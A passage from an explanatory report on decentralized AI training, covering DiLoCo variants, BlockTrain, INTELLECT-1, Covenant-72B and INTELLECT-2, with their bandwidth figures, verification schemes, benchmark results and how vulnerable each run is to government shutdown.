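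Epoch AI expresses the price in computation, based on a 2025 scaling study by Zachary Charles and colleagues. By its reading, going from one replica to eight harms the model about as much as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same factor, then:

computation needed, relative to one replica = 1.5^(log₈ *M*)

For 10,000 replicas, log₈ 10,000 is about 4.43, and 1.5^4.43 is about 6. Each doubling of the number of replicas adds about 14%.

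Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and it goes far beyond the evidence. Ten thousand replicas is 1,250 times the number used to make the estimate, and 625 times the 16 replicas in Google's largest tests of 2026. Nobody has tested whether training works at all with that many. The shape of the curve is also a guess. If each eightfold increase added 0.5 to the penalty instead of multiplying it by 1.5, 10,000 replicas would need only 3.2 times as much computation.

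The penalty matters much less for a company with a few large sites. By the same formula, two sites would need about 14% more computation than one. In Google's tests, performance barely changed even with eight replicas. A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 68.0 on text tests, against 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on image tests, against 56.2.

These tests are too insensitive to rule out a penalty of 1.5. When Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way on ten times as much data, its text score rose by 6.7 points. At that rate, a 1.5-fold difference in computation would change the score by only about one point. The 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with DiLoCo after a short run and slightly better after a run 50 times as long, so longer training may reduce the penalty.

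Results after fine-tuning are also mixed. When Google fine-tuned 5-billion-parameter models in the same way, the one trained with DiLoCo scored lower than the ordinarily trained one on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) but higher on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8). Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers' version of DiLoCo produced worse models than ordinary training.

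### Training without waiting

DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo still make every replica wait for the slowest one at each exchange. If a data center goes offline, the others finish their local steps and then stop. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google introduced in April 2026, removes that wait.

Each replica, which the developers call a learner, trains continuously and reports its progress to a central program, the syncer. When a fragment is due for an update, the syncer needs responses from a minimum number of learners, which can be as low as one. If there is time to spare, it waits briefly for more. It then collects their versions of the fragment, calculates the outer update, and sends it to all the learners while they keep training.

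A fast learner gets through more data than a slow one, so the syncer gives each version a weight:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

The first factor gives more weight to a learner that has processed more data since its last update, and the second to one that processed more data per step. An offline learner has a weight of zero.

In one experiment, Douillard and colleagues combined two generations of Google's TPU accelerators, so some learners were at least 18% slower than others. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the cluster spent 84% of its time on useful work. When it went ahead with the first to respond, useful work rose to 100% of its time, but the average image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the short extra wait kept the cluster fully busy and brought the score back up to 37.0.

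After a short absence, a learner can resume with its old parameters and receive the fragments it missed. After a longer one, it copies the parameters and optimizer state from a working learner while the rest keep training. New machines can join a run in the same way. In one test, expanding a run from 4 learners to 16 for part of the time shortened it by 38%. Ordinary training with the same extra chips was only 20% faster, partly because it has to stop whenever machines join or leave.

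### Simulated failures

Google tested how this design handles hardware failures by simulating clusters with far more chips than the thousands it actually used. The simulation assumed that each chip fails about once a year, roughly six times as often as in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run. At that rate, a chip in a cluster of 1.2 million would fail every 26 seconds on average.

The table gives the goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training. After a failure, an elastic system pauses briefly and then continues on the remaining chips.

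| Simulated chips | Ordinary training | Elastic training | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

The company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares 88% with 27%. Comparing 88% with the 58% for elastic training is fairer, since large developers already use such systems, and the advantage is still substantial. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under these simulated failures also did about as well as one trained with no failures, which suggests that the interruptions do little harm to the model.

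Decoupled DiLoCo also needs much less bandwidth than ordinary training. In another simulation, with a 5-billion-parameter model, eight data centers and one-second steps, ordinary training needed links of 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit updates needed 0.84 gigabits per second.

With five-second steps, 50 megabits per second, slightly less than a 60-megabit home connection can provide, was enough to keep the chips busy half the time. But each participant would need enough chips to finish a step in five seconds, and about 80 gigabytes of accelerator memory to train a full replica of even this fairly small model.

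### Training over long distances

Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners in four regions of the United States, with links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second between them. Douillard says existing connections between data centers can generally provide this speed. The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data center, because the learners could finish exchanging data while their chips were still computing.

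It was also more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links, but Douillard and colleagues call their own comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning to train conventionally would have reserved much more bandwidth.

Other researchers have tried larger models on slower links. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, describes DiLoCoX, a variant of DiLoCo whose developers used it to partly train a 107-billion-parameter model. They report that it ran 357 times faster than a standard exchange of full gradients. However, they simulated the slow network by using software to limit traffic between their machines to 1 gigabit per second, so the experiment did not test real distances or unreliable connections.

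In November 2026 the company Core Automation reported a run over a much greater distance. According to its own write-up, it trained a model with roughly 32 billion parameters across two sites about 9,000 miles apart, connected by a 25-gigabit-per-second link.

Even that fast link would be far too slow for ordinary training. A full set of 32-bit gradients for this model is 128 gigabytes and would take 41 seconds to send. If each step took about six seconds, like Meta's, the chips would be computing only 13% of the time. If the sites instead exchanged one twenty-fourth of the model per step in 16-bit form, as in Google's setup, each transfer would take less than a second.

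Distance also adds a delay that extra bandwidth cannot remove. Light in an optical fiber takes at least 70 milliseconds to travel 9,000 miles. This delay hardly matters when sites exchange data every few seconds, but it would make tensor parallelism far too slow. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 500 exchanges between chips for each passage of text, which would take 35 seconds at 70 milliseconds each. Each site therefore still needs a conventional cluster for any model too large for one chip.

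### If a site is lost

Decoupled DiLoCo considerably weakens the argument that tight coupling makes training fragile. Douillard reports that training continued after losing entire learners, and that the learners rejoined the run when they came back.

Losing a site would still slow the run. Suppose eight equal sites are 30 days into a 90-day run when one closes for good. The other seven would need about 69 days to finish what would have been 60 more days of work. In a run on two sites, like Core Automation's, losing either one would halve the speed.

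If a site were shut down, very little finished work would be lost, because every site has a full copy of the model. In Google's setup, no fragment of that copy is normally more than a few dozen steps, or minutes, out of date. Pluralis's Agora run is more exposed to losing work because no contributor has the whole model. But a government that seizes one DiLoCo site gets a nearly current copy of the model.

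In Google's tests, the simulated chips failed at random and came back after a delay, whereas in a government crackdown, police might close several sites on the same day and keep the hardware. The syncer is also a single point of control. It runs on ordinary processors instead of accelerators, so it should be easier to replace than a cluster, but someone who hasn't been arrested would have to replace it.

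Some researchers are trying to make training less dependent on exact synchronization. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a method in which each machine exchanges updates with a few others at a time, so their copies of the model agree only approximately. The method tolerated failures better than DiLoCo and kept the machines busier, but training progress was comparable or slightly worse. The largest models in these experiments had about a billion parameters.

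The sites are hard to overlook. Training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with DiLoCo would need a cluster of roughly 128 H100s at every site, far above the registration threshold in the agreement MIRI discusses. Epoch AI considers computing easy to track even when a developer spreads it over many large data centers, provided dedicated fiber connects them.

The sites in these demonstrations also had known owners. Google operated all eight learners in its 12-billion-parameter run and managed them with the same software. An American court could have stopped all eight with an order to the company, without sending anyone to a data center. Sites 9,000 miles apart will usually be under different governments, which makes it harder to raid both, but a government with power over the company could still order it to stop the run.

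DiLoCo therefore protects a run best against an accident, a power cut or a single hostile government that can reach only some of the sites. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B used related methods with independent contributors, so they are a closer test of training when no single company owns the machines.

### Making the parts of a model independent

All these versions of DiLoCo keep ordinary backpropagation inside each replica, so every site needs enough memory to train the whole model. BlockTrain, which Toth and Oprisa proposed in June 2026, tries to remove the dependence between parts of the model by dividing the layers into blocks and giving each block a training task that does not require the others.

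During training, each block learns to predict the correct continuation of a text from the text itself and a numerical code for that continuation, blurred with random noise. Different blocks train with different amounts of noise. A block needs another block's output only when the finished model produces text. The model then starts from pure noise and passes it through the blocks, from the one trained on the heaviest noise to the one trained on the lightest.

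Several machines can train copies of the same block, and a coordinator averages their changes. Each machine needs to hold only its block and a small shared part of the model. In the main experiments, each machine used only a few gigabytes of accelerator memory.

Toth and Oprisa tested this on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with a model of about 12 layers. Their best version, with three blocks of four layers each, reached a prediction error of 1.359 (lower is better), compared with about 1.32 for an ordinary model in the same setup. The model lost more quality when each machine trained a smaller piece on its own, at least at this scale. In shorter runs, the error was 2.20 with three blocks of four layers and 2.73 with twelve blocks of one layer.

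BlockTrain also depends on updates arriving in time. In a simulation of slow internet connections, the model was almost as good as one trained without delays when 86% of updates met the deadline, but clearly worse when fewer than about 60% did. A longer deadline let in more updates but made each round slower.

Most of the experiments ran on one machine. The largest shared run used six workers on a single server with eight A100 accelerators and reached an error of 1.385. A test over the public internet transferred about 15 gigabytes and reduced the error from 5.58 to 1.81. Toth and Oprisa also report a test of how quickly three machines could run a model with 75.8 billion parameters, but the models in their training experiments were far smaller.

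## INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B: training by independent contributors over the internet

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B used low-communication methods similar to DiLoCo, which Google had tested only on its own machines, to train models on machines that belonged to many separate contributors. INTELLECT-1's developers approved each contributor in advance, but anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B. This open access makes Covenant-72B one of the closest parallels to Bitcoin mining among large training runs.

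### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens over 42 days in October and November 2024 (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, 2024). Thirty sponsors on three continents lent servers, and up to 14 servers with a total of 112 H100s ran at once. Each server trained a full copy of the model, and the servers averaged their pseudo-gradients every 100 steps, or about every 38 minutes.

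Published figures for the length of each exchange differ. Jaghouar and colleagues give one to seven minutes in their introduction, but later give two minutes for servers within the United States and ten for servers worldwide. The medians in their table of measurements are 103 seconds within the United States, 382 seconds with Europe added, and 469 seconds worldwide. The Covenant-72B paper cites an average of 8.3 minutes for INTELLECT-1.

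The medians are the safest figures to use, because they reproduce the reported utilization:

38 minutes / (38 minutes + 469 seconds) ≈ 83%

The averages could still be correct, since some worldwide exchanges took up to twice as long as the median. But Jaghouar and colleagues also write that communication took only 2% to 10% of the total time, although it took about 17% in the worldwide setup.

Training stayed stable when servers joined or left one at a time. When 4 of 12 servers disappeared at once, it became unstable and the team went back to a checkpoint. A police raid would be more like the second case. All the servers also communicated through one private network from the company Tailscale, which slowed exchanges between continents and gave a government one more company to pressure.

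### How SparseLoCo shrinks an update

Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters, about seven times as many as INTELLECT-1. The company Covenant AI organized the run on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own currency, TAO, for AI-related work. Bittensor consists of subnets, each devoted to one task, and Covenant AI ran Subnet 3, called Templar. The TAO Daily, a Bittensor news site, reported the launch in September 2025, and Covenant AI released the model in March 2026.

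In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) call each contributor a peer. Every peer trains a full replica for 30 steps and computes a pseudo-gradient, as in DiLoCo. SparseLoCo, the training method, then throws away most of the pseudo-gradient before sending it. For peer *r*, one round works like this:

Δ_r = θ_old − θ_r

*s*_r = Q(Top-64(0.95*e*_r + Δ_r))

*e*_r,new = 0.95*e*_r + Δ_r − *s*_r

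θ_new = θ_old − α × (average of all *s*_r)

Here θ_old is the shared model at the start of the round and θ_r is the peer's own version after 30 steps. Top-64 divides the numbers into blocks of 4,096 and keeps the 64 with the largest absolute values in each block. Q rounds each of these to one of four values, which takes 2 bits. The peer sends the result, *s*_r. The step size α was 1 for most of the run.

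The peer stores in *e*_r whatever it did not send, and adds 95% of it to the next round's pseudo-gradient. This is called error feedback. Suppose a parameter changes by 3 units in every round, but only changes of at least 5 make it into the top 64. In the first round, the peer sends nothing for this parameter and stores the 3. In the second round, it has 0.95 × 3 + 3 = 5.85, which is large enough to send. Without error feedback, the other peers would never receive this parameter's changes.

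Each value also needs a label giving its position in the block. A block has 4,096 = 2^12 positions, so the label takes 12 bits, six times as much as the value itself. The compression is therefore:

full block: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits

131,072 / 896 ≈ 146

This is the 146-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues report. The comparison is with an uncompressed pseudo-gradient in 32-bit numbers, and with 16-bit numbers the factor would be 73. A more efficient code could shorten the labels to about 7.4 bits, but they found that it took too long to compute.

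### The traffic in one round

The model has about 17.8 million blocks, and each compressed block is 112 bytes, so a peer uploads about 2 gigabytes per round instead of the full 291-gigabyte pseudo-gradient. The upload would take about four and a half minutes at 60 megabits per second, which Epoch AI considers a typical upload speed for a home connection.

Downloads are much larger because every peer fetches the other peers' updates and averages them itself. Each round used at most 20 updates, so a contributing peer had to download up to 19 × 2 = 38 gigabytes. Each peer's traffic in Covenant-72B's design grows with every contributor, whereas the usual way of averaging gradients keeps traffic per replica nearly constant as more replicas join. With 100 contributors, each would download almost 200 gigabytes per round, which would take 53 minutes at 500 megabits per second.

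Lidin and colleagues report that peers computed for 20 minutes per round and spent 70 seconds on everything else, a utilization of 94.5%. They also report that no peer exceeded 500 megabits per second for downloads or 110 for uploads. These figures are inconsistent, because at those speeds the upload would take about two and a half minutes and the downloads about ten, for a utilization of about 62%.

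The limits may have applied to each of a peer's eight chips, or they may actually have been in megabytes per second. Either would bring the total close to 70 seconds. If either is true, the peers had connections of around 4 gigabits per second, which are common in data centers but rare in homes.

Each round took just over 21 minutes, which allows 68 rounds a day, so a peer sent and received up to 2.7 terabytes a day. That is more than 50,000 times the maximum for a Bitcoin mining machine and over 2,000 times the upper estimate for an average Tor user. An average Tor relay running at full capacity would send and receive about as much as the peer.

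Each peer also did about 130 million operations for every byte it sent or received. In one round, it processed about 11.8 million tokens, which took about 5 × 10^18 operations. Folding@home's volunteers had a similar ratio under the earlier assumption of a gigabyte of results per day. By Gray's rule, training Covenant-72B was as suitable for distant computers as protein simulation. But a Folding@home volunteer could return a result days later without delaying anyone, while a Covenant-72B peer had to deliver its work within the round or have it left out.

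### Checking strangers' work

Anyone could join, so Covenant AI needed a way to reject useless or harmful updates. Its system, Gauntlet, relies on a validator program to score the updates and select which ones every peer will use. The validator measures the model's prediction error on a small batch of text before and after applying an update. An update that lowers the error more gets a better score.

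The validator's test takes far less computation than repeating a peer's whole calculation, but it still takes time, so the validator applies it to only some peers in each round and keeps a running ranking of all of them. It also runs quick checks on every peer, for instance to see whether the peer's copy of the model is up to date.

A lazy peer could copy someone else's update. To catch this, the validator gives each peer its own portion of the training data and tests the peer's update on that portion and on other data. If the update improves the model more on the other data, the peer probably did not train on its own portion and receives a negative score. The software also rescales unusually large updates so that no single peer can dominate the average.

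On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and the validator accepted updates from 16.9 of them. Some of the other updates were low quality or looked like copies. Others were surplus, because Covenant AI set the rewards to attract slightly more peers than the run could use. When a contributor dropped out, another could take its place in the next round. At least 70 different peers contributed over the run.

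Still, about three of the 20 places stayed empty in an average round. Developers normally lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, on a schedule that ends when the planned training data runs out. With too few peers, the schedule would have ended before the model had seen all its data, so Covenant AI held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps, or nearly a week of training, before lowering it again.

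Covenant-72B's training still needed a group of experts in charge, even though the computing was distributed. Bitcoin's software adapts automatically when miners leave, but Covenant AI's staff had to notice the shortage of peers and decide how to respond. When progress slowed late in the run, they intervened again and reduced α from 1 to 0.65.

### How good the model is

Covenant-72B is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Lidin and colleagues also compare it with K2, an open 65-billion-parameter model trained in a conventional cluster. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four tests. MMLU covers school and university subjects, ARC-Challenge covers science, and the other two test everyday reasoning.

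| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B, before final phase | Covenant-72B, finished | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.09 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 56.4 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 81.4 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 75.7 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

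Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU comes entirely from a short final phase, in which the peers trained on about 14 billion tokens of better text, including instructions, code and mathematics. Before that phase, it scored lower than both conventional models. The gain probably came more from the choice of text than from where the computers were.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, because the models used different data, tokenizers and training recipes. The cleanest test would be to train the same model on the same text in one cluster, which nobody has done at this size. The results therefore rule out a severe loss of quality from SparseLoCo but not a moderate one.

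Covenant AI also made a chat version through further training that did not involve the peers. It follows precise instructions better than the chat versions of both conventional models, but it scores 55.0 on a set of difficult reasoning problems, against 69.8 for K2 and 63.2 for Llama 2 70B.

Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter Consilience, another large decentralized run, did much worse. After training on 1.2 trillion tokens, it scored 24.2 on MMLU, no better than guessing on a test with four choices per question.

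In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, calls Covenant-72B a meaningful success for distributed training but "a long way from the frontier". Clark estimates that its training used about 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for the leading models.

### What a hostile state could reach

A run can be open to everyone and still depend on a few parts that a government could shut down. Covenant-72B had at least four: the chips, the storage service, the validator and the blockchain.

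Each peer needed at least eight B200s, mainly because of memory. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training the model takes about 1.16 terabytes of memory. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes, while eight H100s have 0.64. Even on B200s, the leftovers from error feedback take up so much space that the software moves them off the chips while the peer is training.

Such a server draws about 14 kilowatts, as much as four Bitcoin mining machines. It also has more computing power than 16 H100s, so every peer would have to register under the international agreement that MIRI discusses. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the contributors as "a few dozen anonymous miners on home internet connections", which is hard to reconcile with this equipment. Most of the servers were probably in data centers, whose operators know who rents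 each server and can switch it off.

Renting one costs about $50 an hour, according to Steffen Cruz of Macrocosmos, another company that trains models on Bittensor. The run took about 6,190 rounds, or 91 days without interruptions, so a peer that stayed for all of it would have paid around $110,000. A government could find 25 customers with bills that large much more easily than it could find thousands of miners.

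Peers exchanged all their updates through R2, a commercial storage service from the American company Cloudflare. Each peer uploaded its update to its own R2 account, and the others downloaded it from there. Peers therefore didn't need to connect to one another directly, and the validator could examine updates before anyone used them. But an American court could have ordered Cloudflare to close the accounts, which would have stopped the exchange of updates for peers in every country.

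Losing the storage service would probably have delayed training but done little permanent damage. Each update is useful for only one round, and the organizers could have rewritten the software to use another provider. A court could then act against the new provider too, but it would first have to identify it and have some power over it.

The validator would be more valuable to an attacker. Whoever controls it can reject honest peers or accept harmful updates, and all the peers apply the updates it accepts. A Bitcoin miner whose pool misbehaves can join a different pool and keep working on the same ledger. Covenant-72B's peers had no second validator to switch to, so they would have had to agree on a replacement to continue training the same model.

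Bittensor recorded the participants and paid them. Shutting down a blockchain is difficult, as Bitcoin's history shows, but a government could make the payments less attractive, for example by banning exchanges from trading TAO, Bittensor's token. Covenant-72B had trouble filling its participant slots even while trading was legal.

Recovery is the run's strongest point. Every peer had the complete model, and Covenant AI published intermediate checkpoints and the finished weights. After a raid, anyone with a recent copy and enough B200 servers could have resumed training. A single surviving peer could have continued alone, but it would have taken about 17 times as long as the average group of contributors.

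### The Bittensor dispute

A conflict within Bittensor tested its independence before any government did. On April 9, 2026, a month after the release of Covenant-72B, Covenant AI left the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called the promise that no single entity controls Bittensor "a lie" and accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping effective control.

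Three people jointly hold the keys needed to approve software upgrades to the network, an arrangement Bittensor presents as shared governance. Dare's central charge is that Steeves controls this group and makes changes whenever he likes. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending TAO payments to Covenant AI's subnets, removing the team's power to moderate its own discussion channels, shutting down its infrastructure, and selling tokens to put financial pressure on the company.

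The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied the specific accusations the next day. He said that he cannot suspend payments and had only sold some of his holdings in the company's three subnets, which he said were not running. He put these sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts, but said that Dare was removing honest criticism. He did not respond to the claim that he controls the upgrade keys.

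The public record does not show who is right. Even by Steeves's account, his sales changed how much the network paid Covenant AI's subnets, because Bittensor bases those payments partly on investors' trades. Steeves said he has no privileges that other holders lack. If so, any wealthy holder, including a government, could presumably influence a subnet's income the same way.

A government that wanted to change Bittensor's rules would need to pressure at most three people with upgrade keys, whether or not one of them dominates. Tor has nine directory authorities in several countries, and Bitcoin has no equivalent keys because its participants choose which software to run.

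TAO lost 15% of its value within two hours of the announcement, which also reduced the earnings of peers on every other subnet. The finished model was unaffected, because anyone could already download it. Dare said Covenant AI would continue working on decentralized training outside Bittensor.

### Runs since Covenant-72B

Subnet 3's remaining supporters renamed it Teutonic and announced a much bigger project. The TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* lists targets of a model with 1 billion parameters in the first week, 30 billion within a month, and eventually a trillion. BlockEden.xyz reported in April 2026 that the trillion-parameter run would take roughly four weeks.

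The model that appeared in August has 8.6 billion parameters. Its developers market it as a 10-billion-parameter model, according to its description, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Each participant downloaded the best version so far, trained it alone by any method, without pooling computing with the others, and submitted the result. A submission became the new best version if it predicted text clearly better than the old one.

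This competition needs very little communication, since a participant only has to download and upload a file of about 17 gigabytes per attempt. But it wastes a lot of work. In 70 days, challengers won only 203 of 2,163 contests, and the training in the other 1,960, about 91%, did not become part of the model. Because each participant trains alone, the model also has to fit on one participant's hardware.

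Teutonic-I scores 75.3 on MMLU, against 67.1 for Covenant-72B, with less than an eighth as many parameters. Its developers do not list the data that participants used or report checking it for test questions, so the score is weak evidence for the method. The model's technical report lists Steeves as lead author. Subnet 3 survived the loss of the company that built it, but with help from Steeves, whom that company had accused of controlling the network.

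In mid-2026, Macrocosmos, which runs Subnet 9, started training a model with more parameters than Covenant-72B. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes the 100-billion-parameter model, whose layers the company divided among 16 chips. Three replicas ran on 48 A100s in five American data centers. The company stopped the run because of the cost after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, so it used about one seven-hundredth of the computing that went into Covenant-72B.

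Cruz criticizes Covenant-72B for being permissionless only in a technical sense, since almost nobody can afford the eight B200s a participant needs. A participant in Orion-100B needs one A100, which costs about $1.25 an hour. This makes joining much cheaper, but it doesn't make the training itself cheaper, because at the speeds the two projects report, a dollar buys about the same amount of computing on either GPU.

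Macrocosmos had not yet opened Orion-100B to outsiders, and it has reason to be careful. When it opened an earlier 15-billion-parameter run to everyone in June 2025, the system collapsed almost immediately, partly from overload and partly because participants attacked it. The company then spent most of a year experimenting with smaller models.

Pluralis has gone furthest in letting ordinary computers take part. Before Agora, it trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards, according to Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. Exchanges between machines failed so often that some machines could average their updates with only 10% of the others holding the same layers. Pluralis let training continue despite these failures and corrected the growing differences between machines by averaging some of their parameters after every five updates.

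That run also had an authorizer, like Agora. The main runs compare as follows:

| Run | Who could join | Minimum hardware | Full model on each contributor's hardware | Shared services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved sponsors | Eight H100s | Yes | Tailscale network |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone | Eight B200s | Yes | Cloudflare storage, validator, Bittensor |
| Orion-100B | Only Macrocosmos, on rented chips | One A100 | No | Macrocosmos's own systems |
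| Agora | Anyone whose software passes a check | One consumer graphics card | No | Authorizer, Pluralis's monitoring and checkpoints |

Dividing the model among machines lets many more people join, and a state would have to find hundreds of small computers instead of a few dozen expensive servers. But it also makes recovery harder, because a new run would need a surviving copy of every part of the model. Avraham and colleagues split Agora's model into seven stages. If police took all the machines holding one stage, along with Pluralis's checkpoints, the remaining contributors would have to retrain about a seventh of the model from scratch.

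## INTELLECT-2 and the AI work that splits more easily

The contributors to INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B had to keep exchanging updates because each group was pretraining a single model. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems, lets most machines work without exchanging data with one another. Prime Intellect tested this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2. Outside contributors' machines generated and scored answers, and a central cluster used them to update the model.

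### Why reinforcement learning is less coupled

INTELLECT-2 used a common method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes a group of answers to each problem, 16 in this case, and a program gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In the simplest version of the method, each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = score − average score of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

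Machines working on different problems don't need to communicate with each other. Each one downloads the model, writes its answers and sends them back, much like a volunteer's computer in Folding@home. Updating the model is the only step that requires tightly coupled machines.

Kryś and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning can involve 1,000 forward passes, in which the model makes predictions, for every backward pass, while pretraining involves only one. This ratio exaggerates the difference in computation, because a model generates only one token per forward pass but trains on a whole answer at once. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six.

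Writing answers still takes up most of the chips' time. Epoch AI explains that memory speed limits this work more than arithmetic does, because a chip has to read the entire model from memory to produce each token. An H100 can read a 64-gigabyte model about 52 times per second. If it wrote one answer at a time, it would use less than 1% of the computing speed it can realistically reach. Writing many answers at once is more efficient because they share each reading of the model.

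Developers also discard groups in which every answer got the same score, so the machines have to write more answers than the update uses.

### One step of INTELLECT-2

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning. They trained it for two weeks on 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming tasks. Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributing machines.

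Each step began when the central cluster sent out the latest weights, a 62-gigabyte file. Relay servers passed it on in pieces, so contributors could start downloading before a relay had the whole file. The broadcast took 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 590 megabits per second. The contributors' machines then wrote and scored answers until the cluster had 4,096 usable ones, 16 for each of 256 problems.

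Collecting enough checked answers took another 22 minutes in a run with shorter answers and 29 minutes in the main run. The delay between new weights and a full batch was therefore:

shorter answers: 14 + 22 = 36 minutes

main run: 14 + 29 = 43 minutes

The cluster needed only 21 or 22 minutes to train on a batch, so it could complete about two steps in the time it would have spent waiting for fresh answers. It therefore trained on answers from a version of the model that was two steps old. Jaghouar and colleagues had found in an earlier test that a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned as well from answers up to four steps old as from fresh ones. That test limited the model to 2,048 tokens of text, far fewer than INTELLECT-2 needed.

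A home connection that downloads 100 megabits per second would take 83 minutes to receive the weights, about as long as four training steps. The download alone would put the contributor at the limit of what the test covered, before any time spent writing answers.

Uploads were much smaller. If each of the 4,096 answers had 10,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token, their text would total around 160 megabytes across all contributors. In ordinary pretraining, a single replica of a model this size would send 128 gigabytes of gradients per step.

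A contributor's work also passes Gray's test for distant computing fairly easily. A machine reaches 100,000 operations per byte of the 62-gigabyte download after writing about 97,000 tokens, or ten long answers. By this measure, about 400 machines could share a batch of 4,096 answers, though Bitcoin mining is still far easier to spread across machines.

Adding machines would speed up each step only to a point, although Jaghouar and colleagues call inference (running the model) "infinitely parallelizable". In the run with shorter answers, the first file of answers arrived about 10 minutes after the broadcast. Extra machines of the same kind could have shortened the next 12 minutes, but not the first 10.

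### Checking strangers' answers

A dishonest contributor could save money by running a smaller model or submitting answers to easy problems. Prime Intellect's main defense is TOPLOC. As the contributor's machine generates an answer, it regularly records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal results. A trusted validator then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the fingerprints.

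The validator can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once instead of one by one, so checking an answer is up to 100 times faster than generating it. Recording the fingerprints slows the contributor by only about 1%. Pretraining has no similarly efficient way to confirm that a gradient is correct.

The validator also checks for cheating that the fingerprints alone would not reveal. A contributor might write with a small model and use the large one only to produce the fingerprints, but the small model's word choices would be unusual for the large one. A contributor might also stop early to save time, so the validator rejects an ending to which the model gave a probability below 10%. A formula assigns problems based on the contributor's address and the step number, so contributors cannot pick easy ones.

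Validators can check a random sample and still catch persistent cheats. If they checked one file in ten, a contributor who submitted 20 bad files would have an 88% chance of being caught (1 − 0.9²⁰). The penalty was a fine and removal from the run.

These checks limit which computers can take part. Jaghouar and colleagues say contributors can use consumer graphics cards, but the model needs at least three 24-gigabyte cards just to hold its weights. Kryś and colleagues give the example of an Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory that can run the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The model would have to be compressed to about six bits per parameter to fit, and TOPLOC rejects answers from a compressed model unless the organizers chose that version for everyone.

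### What remained central

Anyone with suitable hardware could contribute to INTELLECT-2, but Prime Intellect ran the training cluster, the validators, the relay servers and the orchestrator, a program that invited machines and assigned them work. A separate service recorded each machine's hardware and internet address. Cloudflare, which also stored Covenant-72B's updates, protected the connections to these services.

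Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the orchestrator and the registration service could be single points of failure, and plan to replace both with a network in which machines find one another. They considered letting contributors pass the weights directly to each other, but rejected this because it would have exposed contributors' addresses to attackers.

A government that seized half the contributors' machines would have slowed the run without damaging the model, while seizing the training cluster would have stopped the run immediately. But every active contributor had downloaded a recent copy of the full model, so another group could have resumed training from one of those copies. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, that group would have needed about 512 gigabytes of accelerator memory, or at least seven H100s.

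### Did the model improve?

INTELLECT-2 scored slightly better than QwQ-32B on most benchmarks in Prime Intellect's own testing. The benchmarks included AIME, a mathematics competition; LiveCodeBench, which tests programming; GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science; and IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
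| AIME 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

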